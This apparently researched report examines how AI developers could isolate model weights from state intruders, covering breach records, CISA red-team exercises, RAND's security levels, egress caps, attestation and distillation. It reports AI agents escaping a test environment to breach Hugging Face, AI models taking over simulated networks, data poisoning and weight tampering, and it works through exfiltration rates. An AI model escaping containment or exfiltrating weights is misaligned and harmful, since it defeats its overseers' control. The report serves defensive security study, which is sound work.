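Barriers that differ widely in effectiveness can have the same success rate in published cases, because companies don't discover or publish every case. Suppose, using invented numbers, that barriers stop 80 of 100 intruders, and companies publish one in ten of those successes and seven in ten of the failures. The record then contains eight successes and 14 failures, so barriers held in 36 per cent of published cases. Now suppose barriers stop only 20 of 100 intruders, and companies publish all 20 successes but discover and publish only 36 of the 80 failures. The share is again 36 per cent.

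Nobody knows how often such breaches are published, so the count cannot be used to estimate how often barriers work. The evidence about the routes intruders took is more reliable, because a documented route certainly existed, even if others remain unknown.

### Evidence that depends less on disclosure

#### Mandiant's investigations

Mandiant investigates some intrusions that its clients never announce. Technology firms accounted for 17 per cent of its investigations in 2025, more than any other sector. Its published figures cover how intruders entered and how long they stayed, but not the share of intrusions that a barrier stopped. However, its description of how intruders move between systems matches the cases.

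Intruders increasingly attack the systems that administrators use to control virtual machines. According to Mandiant, someone with access to the storage can copy a whole virtual disk, including the database of staff logins, without signing in to the machine that uses it. The firewall and security software on that machine would not prevent this. Mandiant therefore advises companies to put these management systems on a separate firewalled network, reachable only from dedicated workstations, and to remove them from the Windows domain that manages office accounts.

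Kutscher describes spy groups that take over routers and VPN equipment and copy the passwords and other data that pass through. Those groups may get what they want without entering a workstation or server, so they may never need to cross into production. In such cases, even a perfect barrier around production would not be counted as a success.

#### CISA's exercises

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs red-team exercises, in which authorised testers imitate attackers. The testers know what they tried and where they failed, so there is much less doubt about whether logs that show no intrusion mean that none happened. Four advisories published between 2023 and 2026 cover exercises at five organisations.

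In a 2022 exercise described by CISA (2023), the attacking team moved between an infrastructure operator's geographically separate sites and reached systems next to its most sensitive ones. Comeau (2023) reports that requests for a second login factor then kept the team out of one sensitive system, and that it did not complete a workable plan to enter another. Here a barrier clearly stopped an attacker who wanted to get through, although the organisation had apparently not kept its sites well separated.

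Other organisations did worse. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a team that entered through a back door left by an earlier security test, moved from the outer buffer zone into the internal network, and took over the whole domain and several sensitive systems. In early 2023 CISA ran an unannounced test of a federal agency, imitating a state intruder. ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program* reports that the agency did not notice for five months and that the testers found too little separation between its networks.

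CISA's most recent advisory covers two simultaneous exercises, at a government services organisation and a water utility. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, reports that the testers gained full control of both domains and reached sensitive systems and cloud accounts. Staff at the government organisation dismissed a real alert as a false alarm, and the testers read the security team's email to check that nobody was looking for them. The organisation never noticed the intrusion, so it would have had nothing to disclose if the testers had been spies.

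The water utility was much quicker, isolating three infected computers within 2, 10 and 20 minutes, according to WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026). The testers had to continue on the assumption that they were already inside. They then found a password in an unprotected file and used it to obtain the secret that protects Windows login tickets. With that secret they could impersonate anyone in the domain, much as Storm-0558 had done with Microsoft's key.

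The testers did not reach the utility's control network, which operates its equipment. They found connection files that pointed to a gateway in front of it and logged in to the gateway with a password from another server. But the gateway had no outbound internet access, so their software could not run, and security staff quarantined it. Paganini points out that the path was still there. Blocking the gateway's internet access gave the staff time to act, even though its login had not kept the testers out.

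These exercises have biases of their own. CISA chooses which results to publish, and some organisations ask for a test because they expect to learn from it. None of the five was a technology firm, and a large cloud company may have better defences. Real state intruders, however, can wait years for an opportunity, whereas testers have to stop when the exercise ends.

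## How AI developers plan to isolate model weights

Unlike a signing key, which can be used without leaving one small device, model weights must be loaded onto AI chips, often a great many of them, before the model can run. But the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) can fill a terabyte or more, so they take much longer to steal than a key. The main plans for isolating weights rely on this.

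### Where the weights are and who needs them

In its report *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024), a US research organisation, distinguishes five environments that a developer has to protect.

| Environment | Who or what uses the weights | What has to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Software that adjusts the weights | Progress measurements and, eventually, the finished model |
| Research | Staff who modify the model or study how it works | Results of experiments |
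| Internal use | Employees and the company's own programs | The model's answers |
| Public service | Customers, who send requests over the internet | The model's answers, in large volumes |
| Another organisation's premises | The customer's own machines | A full copy of the weights |

Most people who use a model never need access to its weights. Customers just send and receive text, as do employees who ask the model to write code. Researchers are harder to accommodate because some fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular purpose) and others examine its internal numbers to find out how it reaches an answer. Popular software for this work gives the researcher full access to the weights, so anyone who controls the researcher's account could copy them.

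In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) said that some weights were still on researchers' laptops, although she expected developers to move them into data centres. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or impractical.

### RAND's five security levels

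RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. They range from exploiting out-of-date software to bribing an employee or storming the building. Several, including stolen passwords, wiretaps and badly protected copies, also featured in the breaches at technology firms. RAND also sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and defined a security level to match each class.

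| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Where the weights are | Limits on copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Mainly with ordinary cloud providers | The company restricts access and logs it |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Only on servers, never on laptops | The company prevents stray copies or searches for them |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few centrally managed places, on dedicated machines | Nobody can read the weights directly without further restrictions |
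| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Physically separate systems with a few defined connections | Hardware caps all outgoing data |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | A completely disconnected network, except for copies that serve customers | Strict rules stop even approved staff from carrying out large amounts of data |

SL4 and SL5 differ in how much effort a state puts into one target. The most capable states can run more than 100 SL4-level operations a year, but they give top priority to only a handful.

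#### Using weights without copying them

At SL3, RAND offers developers three ways to let staff work with weights:

- Staff can use functions that the security team has checked, such as one that accepts text and returns the model's answer. The checks have to be thorough. A function that reads a single weight looks harmless, but an intruder could call it repeatedly until they had every weight.
- Staff can run any code they like on a protected server that limits its total output, for example to 1 per cent of the size of the weights per year.
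- Staff can work freely in a sealed room whose computers have no outside connection, provided that guards keep storage devices from entering or leaving.

RAND suggests giving at most 100 people access to the capped server and at most 50 access to the sealed room, and letting at most 20 copy the weights. Making a full copy, for instance to set up a new data centre, would need approval from several people, including a senior executive. At least two people would have to approve any change to sensitive code.

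SL4 extends the cap to every connection. Requests would pass through simple, specialised hardware that can query the model but cannot run other programs, so an intruder could not install tools on the hardware. RAND also calls for four independent layers of defence at SL4, compared with two at SL3 and eight at SL5. Each layer must be strong enough to protect the weights if all the others fail.

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. It recommended developing devices similar to hardware security modules (HSMs) but designed to run models. The experts agreed on most of SL1 and SL2 but much less on the top levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. The requirements for SL4 and SL5 are therefore informed judgements rather than test results.

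### A draft standard for SL5

In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that Thiergart co-leads, published a more detailed design, the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026). The draft assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The task force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to activate it within six months. The draft focuses on what takes longest to prepare, such as secure buildings, suitable chips and staff vetting.

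The design places isolated "weight enclaves" inside a larger isolated environment, the SL5 Network. The SL5 Network has no connection to any external network. Staff use it for research and development, and it can link several offices and data centres. The enclaves hold only the weights and the software that needs direct access to them.

All traffic between sites passes through at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so it stays protected if one device has a flaw. This addresses the kind of tapping used on Google's and Yahoo's data-centre links, but Thiergart and colleagues are not sure that even two devices can protect a long-distance link from the strongest states.

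The enclaves have stricter rules. Each must fit in a single building, and no network may connect two of them directly. Every program must pass testing and carry a digital signature before it runs there. Experiments that an AI model writes and runs itself take place outside the enclave, on confined machines with few privileges. Two authorised people must always be present in the physically protected areas, and two must approve the most sensitive operations on the weights.

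#### What still has to cross

A network without outside connections cannot serve the public. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a developer that gets most of the value of its models by using them internally to automate AI research. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart asked whether a developer could keep running models for customers at all under SL5. If it offered the same model to the public from an ordinary data centre, an intruder could ignore the enclave and try to steal that copy.

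Training also requires bringing in large amounts of outside data, which could contain text or code designed to corrupt a model or take control of it. The draft requires developers to hold this data in a separate staging area until automated screening clears it, with people reviewing suspicious items. But Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that no available method reliably detects such attacks by a sophisticated opponent.

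The draft credits OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, among others, for their contributions. It states that this credit does not imply endorsement, so their help does not commit either company to the design.

### How a cap on outgoing data works

An egress bandwidth limit caps how much data can leave an environment in a given time. Unlike a firewall, it also slows down an intruder who has taken over a permitted connection, even if nobody has noticed the break-in. A developer could set one up as follows:

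1. Estimate how much data a thief would need. This is less than the size of the stored model, because a model still works fairly well with each weight rounded to four bits, and part of a model may be enough to be dangerous. RAND advises assuming a tenth of the stored size or less.
2. Decide what share of that amount may leave in a year. RAND's example for SL4 is 5 per cent.
3. Convert the share into a rate.
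4. Install cables or other hardware that cannot carry data any faster, and make sure that all the connections together stay within the limit.
5. Monitor what uses up the allowance, in case an intruder is hiding stolen data in ordinary traffic.

The calculation in the third step is:

permitted rate = data a thief needs × permitted share ÷ one year

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model takes up two terabytes and a thief would need a tenth of that, or 200 gigabytes. A yearly limit of 5 per cent of the amount needed would allow ten gigabytes, or about 320 bytes a second. That rate, roughly 50 English words a second, is enough for a small group of researchers to read their results but far too little for a popular chatbot.

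An intruder with administrator rights could change a limit set in software, but someone would have to enter the building and replace the cable to raise a limit built into it.

#### Choosing the number

RAND's examples show how hard it is to choose a limit. For SL3, it suggests keeping total yearly output below 1 per cent of the size of the weights, but also suggests allowing each approved researcher a gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts. Together they could send out 600 gigabytes a year, which is 60 per cent of a one-terabyte model. Even one account could slightly exceed the limit. To stay within it with 50 accounts, a developer would need much smaller quotas or a much larger model.

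The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about these caps. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, and others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. RAND called for more research on the right threshold, and the 2026 draft standard still does not set one.

A cap on outgoing data also depends on the weights being much larger than everything else that has to leave. It will stop working if future models with dangerous abilities are small, or if useful output grows to a size similar to that of the weights. A cap also doesn't protect the methods used to train a model. Thiergart points out that some of these secrets are only a few lines of code, which would pass through any practical limit almost immediately.

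#### What it costs researchers

Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving bandwidth by processing results inside the enclave and sending out only what people need. For example, the enclave could remove a model's intermediate reasoning and release only the final answer. But a researcher investigating why the model made a mistake may need that reasoning.

Tools that handle large amounts of data can move into the enclave, where they don't use up the allowance. But the draft bans interactive programming there, so researchers cannot run a piece of code, look at the result and change it a minute later. Each new version has to go through testing and signing first, which could make a study with many small changes very slow.

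A tight cap on data transfer between enclaves might make training across several sites impossible, because it would block the large updates that chips exchange while training a model. Staff would have to carry anything above the limit on encrypted storage devices. Thiergart and colleagues raise the possibility of exchanging updates this way once a day, but call the idea speculative. The devices would also create a permitted route around the cap, so a developer would have to guard them as carefully as the enclave itself.

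### A government programme to reach SL5

Some of this may be too expensive for a company to build alone. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a 2025 essay by Nevo, the RAND report's first author, argues that companies will spend too little on security because they bear only part of the harm from a theft. A company that spends heavily also falls behind competitors that don't. Nevo therefore wants the US government to prepare the necessary technology and buildings, even if it does not use them immediately.

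His plan for secure data centres has three stages. Government agencies would first study whether they could convert existing buildings and what a new one would require. They would then build small pilot facilities that run finished models but do not train large new ones. Finally, government and industry would build full-scale centres at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and public-private partnerships would operate them, much as they operate the US national laboratories.

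The pilots could also provide emergency housing for models found to be dangerous after training. Moving a model there would protect it from later theft, but would not help if an intruder had already copied the weights from the developer's ordinary data centre. A developer would therefore need strong protection before it knew how capable the finished model would be.

Nevo also proposes that teams from US intelligence agencies and the military's Cyber Command attack important AI systems every quarter. The teams would use unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and employees' credentials, and developers would have to fix serious weaknesses quickly. Like CISA's red-team exercises, these tests could show where capable attackers failed and what stopped them.

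Thiergart agrees that SL5 requires government help but doubts that ordinary government methods would suit AI companies. Security clearances take too long, many technical staff are not US citizens, and few engineers want to move to a remote data centre. Dividing information strictly among small teams would also slow research. The Task Force's design therefore lets people work from offices in cities such as San Francisco, but those offices must meet the same physical standards as the data centres.

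### What developers say they do

Anthropic's May 2025 report on its ASL-3 Standard describes controls of the kind that RAND recommends, including egress bandwidth controls, two-person approval, restrictions on the software that staff computers can run, and formal procedures for making changes. The presence of a bandwidth control does not show how tight the limit is. ASL-3 is a level on Anthropic's own scale and is not the same as RAND's SL3. The company said it was protecting the weights against non-state attackers and expected its first version to be imperfect.

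The policy behind ASL-3 was slightly broader. It covered criminals, corporate spies, the company's own employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*. It excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. It also excluded state operations that use new combinations of techniques against a chosen target, so the SolarWinds attack would probably have been out of scope.

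That critique argues that Anthropic probably fell short even of this standard. Its author was an outsider who had not inspected the company's systems, so the argument is weaker evidence than an audit. Anthropic comprehensively rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026, so the exclusions above describe its position in 2025.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI had promised less, according to Nevo's reading of the policies they had in 2025. DeepMind planned to raise security to SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. By RAND's definition, SL2 is not meant to stop criminal syndicates or insiders, let alone states. Nevo found that OpenAI had not committed to any specific security measures, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Nevo was arguing for government action, and a company may do more than it promises,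 so his reading of their commitments does not establish how secure the companies were.

In May 2025, Thiergart's rough estimate was that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, while the most advanced were perhaps starting on parts of SL4 and some others were well behind. She based this on her impression from working with the companies, which do not publish such ratings.

These are company statements, an outsider's criticism and informal estimates, and none comes from an independent test. They help show which attackers a company had in mind. To judge whether a cap on data transfer would stop a thief, outsiders would need to know the rate, which connections it covers and whether testers had tried to get data past it.

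### Weights that only approved chips can decrypt

Network isolation offers no protection once a developer gives a copy of its weights to a customer. Some governments and companies want to run models on their own machines, and a contract cannot physically prevent them from copying the files. Developers could send the weights encrypted and release the key only to approved hardware.

The planned isolation relies on confidential computing, which Microsoft also uses for its token-signing services. The chip processes data in a protected area that even the machine's owner cannot read, and it can produce signed evidence, called attestation, of what it is and which software it is running. RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw confidential computing as an important next step for protecting weights. For SL4, RAND specifies that the protected area should run only approved code, which decrypts the weights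 and releases nothing but the model's answers.

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, released an open standard called Weight Custody Manifest. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes how it works:

1. The program that will run the model asks a separate service, the key broker, for a challenge that works only once.
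2. The processor, and the AI chip if required, sign evidence that links this challenge to the program now running. Because the challenge is new, an attacker cannot reuse old evidence.
3. The broker checks that the signatures are valid, that the evidence is recent, and that nobody has revoked the certificates behind it.
4. If everything matches the developer's conditions, the broker encrypts the decryption key so that only that program can use it. Otherwise it sends no key.

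The developer can withdraw access if the conditions change. That could stop an approved machine from getting the key again, but it would not protect weights that someone had already copied in decrypted form.

#### How far the demonstrations have got

OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip, and on servers with AMD and Intel processors, but the public demonstration runs both sides of the exchange in one ordinary program, with artificial evidence and a placeholder key. A set of 91 tests checks the logic but skips the cryptographic verification of AI chips. Anyone can therefore confirm that the rules work as written, but a developer would have to test the hardware separately.

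A more serious limit is that the broker accepts any valid signature. An attacker who physically extracts the signing key from an approved chip can forge evidence that looks genuine. Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on confidential computing chips, and OPAQUE does not claim to have solved the problem. It matters most on a customer's premises, where the people with physical access to the chip may be the ones the developer is worried about.

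Thiergart and colleagues found similar gaps in current AI chips. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, some protections depend on the computer's main processor, so the AI chip cannot enforce them by itself. Manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. The draft standard calls for chips that control access to their own memory, encrypt data sent between them and detect tampering. Such features take years to develop, so AI developers need to request them from manufacturers well before they plan to use the chips.

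An intruder who controls the surrounding computer might also misuse signed code by running approved operations in an order that nobody intended, gradually extracting the weights. Thiergart and colleagues mention two possible defences. A chip could accept operations only in an approved sequence, as in a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC, or developers could combine many small operations into larger ones and check that these cannot leak data. They list as an open question whether either defence is feasible for normal AI work.

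Even if a chip had none of these weaknesses, an intruder who had taken over an authorised account could still use the model without copying its weights, or collect enough of its answers to train an imitation. RAND lists this second method, called distillation, among its 38 routes and recommends watching for unusual numbers and patterns of requests.

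## Whether the record applies to model weights

Investigators did not report that a state had copied model weights in any of the 21 intrusions. Five of the 21 involved Google or Microsoft, which both build large AI models today, but the intruders sought mail, code, secrets and customer data. Microsoft never named the other internal systems that Midnight Blizzard entered in 2023–24, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them held weights. AI agents that had escaped from a test environment carried out the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so it was not a state intrusion. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* mentions the incident.

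The record therefore applies to model weights only by analogy. The strength of the analogy depends on how closely weights resemble the keys, code and services that states reached.

### Weights compared with keys and code

| | Signing key | Source code | Weights of a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | A few kilobytes at most | Often gigabytes | A terabyte or more |
| Copies | One key store and its backups | The repository and many programmers' laptops | One at each site that runs the model, plus versions saved during training |
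| Daily use | Programs request signatures, and nobody reads the key | Programmers read and edit it | Chips read the weights constantly, and a few researchers need direct access |
| After a theft | The owner replaces the key | The owner can fix flaws and change passwords but can't recall the code | The owner can neither recall the copy nor switch it off |

In daily use, weights are more like a key than like code. Thousands of programmers have to read a company's code, but an engineer can get an answer from a model without having its weights, just as a mail service can accept a login token without having the private key that signed it. This is the best reason to think a company could isolate weights more tightly than Microsoft or F5 isolated code. But the developer has to protect every AI chip that holds part of the model, and the links between those chips.

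Stealing weights is more like stealing code, but the consequences are worse. The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a thief can run a stolen model and train it further immediately, without doing any research. The thief still needs enough chips, and the copy loses commercial value as better models appear. But a model that could help someone build a weapon remains dangerous after its developer has replaced it. A barrier that fails once in ten years might be good enough for a key that changes every month, but if it fails once for weights, the loss is permanent.

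### How long it takes to copy a model

The size of the weights is the one advantage that none of the stolen keys had. A model with one trillion parameters (the learned numbers), stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. The time needed to copy it is simply:

copying time = size in bits ÷ bits per second

| What the intruder copies | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second | At 100 kilobits per second |
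|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing key | 2 kilobytes | Under a second | Under a second | Under a second |
| 300,000 SIM keys, as GCHQ collected in 2010 | 4.8 megabytes | Under a second | 4 seconds | 6 minutes |
| Source repository (invented size) | 10 gigabytes | 80 seconds | 2.2 hours | 9 days |
| Model weights | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days | 5 years |

With a good office connection, an intruder could copy the whole model overnight. The slowest connection would stretch the theft to years, but it would not protect a key, which is small enough to copy quickly even at that speed.

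These times assume that the intruder copies every weight at full precision through a single exit, and that the line carries nothing else and never stops. Some of these assumptions make the theft look slower than it could be. If the intruder first rounds each weight to four bits, the time falls from five years to about 15 months. If a tenth of the stored size is enough, as RAND advises assuming, it falls to six months. If the intruder can also use ten exits of 100 kilobits each, the theft takes 18.5 days.

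State intruders often stay long enough for these differences to matter. Mandiant found that the median espionage intrusion in 2025 went undetected for 122 days, long enough to send out about 130 gigabytes at a steady 100 kilobits per second. The BRICKSTORM intrusions lasted 393 days on average, enough for about 420 gigabytes. A thief who needed only a tenth of the model, or 200 gigabytes, could therefore take it in 393 days but not in 122. A developer worried about patient state intruders would need a much lower limit. RAND's example for SL4 implies 320 bytes per second, at which 200 gigabytes would take about 20 years.

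### The argument for isolation

Supporters of isolation start from the premise that states often get into corporate IT. The record can't show how often, because it includes only companies that intruders entered. But their argument depends only on the weaker claim that a determined state will probably get in eventually, which the intrusions at Google, Microsoft, RSA, Cloudflare and TeamViewer are enough to support. The premise also leaves out attacks that bypass corporate IT. The NSA and GCHQ took data from Google's private cables without going through its office network, so a developer can't plan only for infected laptops.

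The next premise is that intruders mostly took things that corporate IT could reach or that staff had copied out of the protected area. Whether this is true depends on what "reach" means. Intruders got to 20 assets by a route that investigators could describe, and only seven of these had no separation or had left the protected area. Intruders crossed into the other 13 or used them in place, generally through accounts, sessions and links that the company needed for its own work. If "reach" includes those permitted connections, the premise is true but no longer shows that separation works, because the protection depends on which connections a company leaves in place.

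The argument therefore depends mostly on the last premise, that a developer can keep weights with fewer connections and fewer copies than other valuable assets. This is right in principle. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a company can gather weights, unlike research knowledge, on a few secured servers. Even RAND's second-lowest security level keeps weights off laptops, which prevents many attacks on staff computers like those that let intruders in at Piriform, JumpCloud and Safe.

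Developers don't always do what they can, though. Training programs regularly save the weights so that a fault doesn't destroy weeks of work, and each saved version is another copy to protect. Every data centre that serves the model also needs a copy. In 2025 Thiergart still believed that some weights were on researchers' laptops. A developer would have to find and delete such copies before the premise applied to it.

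Even if all three premises hold, the record contains very little evidence about environments as isolated as the ones developers are planning. Gemalto's key-making networks are the only example with no outside connection, and the only account of them comes from Gemalto itself. Calculations of how long weights would take to copy provide better support for isolating them, because they don't depend on how other companies fared.

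### The argument against isolation

Sceptics reply that every useful system keeps some connections and that intruders use them, as they did in all six crossings. But what intruders can steal over a connection depends on its bandwidth. The link to RSA's seed warehouse easily had enough for the seeds, and almost any link that carries an administrator's commands has enough for a key. Model files are much larger, so a link that carries commands into a weight enclave can have far too little bandwidth to carry the weights out.

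The objection is stronger for other kinds of harm. An intruder who can send commands into the enclave might use the model for their own purposes, as DigiNotar's intruder used the signing keys, or damage it. They might also move the weights to another machine with a faster connection. A narrow exit prevents none of this unless the developer has limited what the commands can do.

The hardest premise to rebut is that developers must serve weights to customers and let staff study them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a popular service sends answers to 100,000 people at once, each receiving 320 bytes, or about 50 words, per second. The answers total 32 megabytes per second, and a line that fast could carry the two-terabyte model in about 17 hours. An intruder who disguised stolen data as 1 per cent of the traffic would need 72 days to copy the whole model and about a week to copy a tenth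 of it.

A cap on outgoing data can't prevent that without also cutting off customers. The developer would instead have to ensure that only genuine answers leave, which is difficult if the intruder controls the machine that writes them. RAND's specialised hardware for passing on requests is meant to make such control harder to gain.

Isolation is easier to combine with staff research than with serving customers, because a few dozen researchers produce far less data than millions of customers. A developer could also isolate a model only during testing or in-house use, but this protection ends once the developer serves the same weights to the public from an ordinary data centre.

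Sceptics also point out that some firms wrongly believed their systems were isolated. Microsoft thought key material could not leave its signing environment, and DigiNotar had put its certificate servers on a protected network segment in a locked room. These examples show that a company's confidence is poor evidence that its barrier works, but not that such confidence is usually misplaced, because a company whose barrier works has little to announce. Cloudflare also relied on its barrier, which blocked the intruders, according to its logs.

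It is more useful to ask what these companies overlooked, such as Microsoft's crash dumps and DigiNotar's firewall exceptions. An AI developer might similarly overlook a copy of the model that an engineer had saved on an ordinary server to investigate a fault. A limit on transfer speed built into the cables would slow down that engineer as well as an intruder, so it gives some protection against exceptions nobody remembered to forbid. It can't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a storage device.

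Isolation therefore looks considerably more promising for a model that a developer uses only in-house than for one it sells. In both cases, isolation is better at preventing copying than misuse.

### What isolation leaves open

#### Training methods

A developer could protect its weights perfectly and still lose the methods that produced them. These methods, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call "algorithmic insights", include ways of designing a model, preparing its data, improving it after the main training and running it cheaply. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months.

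A stolen model works immediately, while a stolen method is useful only to someone with chips, data and skilled engineers. But the method can improve every model they build afterwards, so for a state with a large AI industry, a good one could be worth more than any single set of weights.

Methods are also much harder to isolate. They exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories, and some are short enough to explain in a conversation or read from someone else's screen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts for a report that lists 44 ways to obtain these secrets, including six they added to RAND's earlier work on weights. Those six include watching a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing an employee into conversation and approaching former staff. The experts thought even amateurs could exploit several of the 44, such as exposed passwords and configuration errors.

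The main defence in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' framework is to divide knowledge into compartments, so that few people know enough to give away a complete method. At the highest level, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments or do that work remotely, and some staff might live on site. AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, so these rules would hamper the research they are meant to protect. Some of the experts with backgrounds in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielding against radio signals were worth the cost, while most of those from intelligence agencies considered them essential.

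The record on source code is the closest precedent for training methods, and it isn't encouraging. The only code the intruders clearly didn't get was F5's NGINX, much of which anyone could already download.

#### Copying through the public interface

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, by training another model on the original's answers. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of extracting billions of tokens, which are words or parts of words, from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies say the Chinese government probably knew.

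According to the agencies, the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and sent requests through "transfer stations", resellers that hide which country a request comes from, so they did not need to break into anything. When a provider blocked one path, the companies' software switched to another. The companies were particularly interested in the models' step-by-step reasoning. The answers are small as well as easy to get, since a billion tokens of English text take up roughly four gigabytes, or 0.2 per cent of the size of a two-terabyte model.

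The agencies write in the warning that DeepSeek used several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. They list GPT-5 among them, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after that period and months after R1 came out. The agencies may be referring to later versions of DeepSeek's models. The mismatch doesn't undermine the general accusation, but the details need evidence beyond the agencies' own statements.

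An imitation may also reproduce only the abilities that the questions covered, whereas stolen weights contain all of the original's abilities. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list distillation among the reasons for DeepSeek's success but also credit its other technical advances. Still, if a state can get much of what it wants through distillation, it has less reason to attack an isolated environment, and the developer benefits less from building one.

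Developers can look for signs of distillation, such as accounts that run day and night or reach their maximum usage as soon as they open. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the agencies' suggested responses, including shortening the model's reasoning, varying its answers and quietly sending suspected accounts to a weaker model. But a genuine customer with unusual habits could also get worse answers without knowing why.

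#### Insiders

None of the 21 cases depended on an employee who knowingly helped a state. This is little evidence of how common such employees are, because the cases were selected for the involvement of hacking groups, which would tend to exclude them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list bribery, extortion, seduction and getting an agent hired among the ways a state could get help from an insider. They think planted employees remain difficult to detect even at the second-highest level of protection.

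A physical cap limits an employee's account as much as an intruder's. The dangerous insiders are the few who can approve a full copy, change the cables or take storage devices out of the building. RAND's rules address this risk by requiring several people to approve such actions, but that doesn't help if the approvers rely on the same false information, as Bybit's did.

#### Cloud hosts

Many AI developers rent some or all of their data centres. The security of the weights then depends on the administrators at both the developer and the data-centre provider, and on how well each company separates its corporate IT from production. The provider also has to keep its customers' systems isolated from one another.

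An experiment by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, shows how that second barrier can fail. AISI describes a configuration error that let an ordinary user of a shared system reach other users' programs and data without any action by the victims. The attack took five steps, which AISI's engineers could follow but thought a routine review would probably have missed. An AI model found the whole path for less than £150. Because this was a test, the owner learned of the error before an intruder did. Any cloud host could cheaply run a similar search on its own systems.

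#### Hardware management controllers

Servers contain small additional computers that let administrators control them remotely. The security firm Eclypsium demonstrated an attack through two kinds, the baseboard management controller and the data processing unit, which helps to run a data centre, according to a CNN report published by Scripps News. From a network with access to either, the researchers could read and change the server's memory in under a minute. They altered a model's weights, which greatly increased the probability it gave for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

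The attack works only if certain protections are off. Nvidia, whose equipment Eclypsium used, said strong memory protections block it and the industry already knew about the methods. Two independent experts who reviewed the research for CNN found it credible. The report describes changing weights, not stealing a whole model, but anyone who can read the memory of a server running a model can read at least part of its weights.

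The network a developer uses to manage servers also leads into the isolated environment, as RSA's permitted server and DigiNotar's management network did. If engineers leave this network out of their calculation when they cap outgoing data, data sent through it won't count toward the cap.

### Attackers that use AI

As far as anyone has reported, the intruders in the 21 cases were people who chose targets, tried passwords and moved between machines at human speed. AI models can now do much of this work themselves. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its previous estimate of eight months (Help Net Security, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, 2026).

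AISI also tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that the model has to take over. The first, The Last Ones, is a weakly defended corporate network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The results changed quickly during 2026.

| Month in 2026 | Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
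| May | The Last Ones | Newer version of Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | Newer version of Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy, a hardened company network | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

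The April result comes from The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, the May results from AISI, and the December results from Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

Zero Energy is the most relevant of these tests, because its layout resembles a technology firm's. The fictional company keeps separate login systems for its offices, its administrators and its research, and its administrators use a dedicated workstation. AISI did not plant a route for the models to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models had to take control of the research systems, starting with a network connection but no password. They designed experiments, built their own tools and combined information from different machines. GPT-6.2 Astra's median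 run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that one run took just over five hours, while AISI had spent five months building and securing the network.

#### What the test says about isolation

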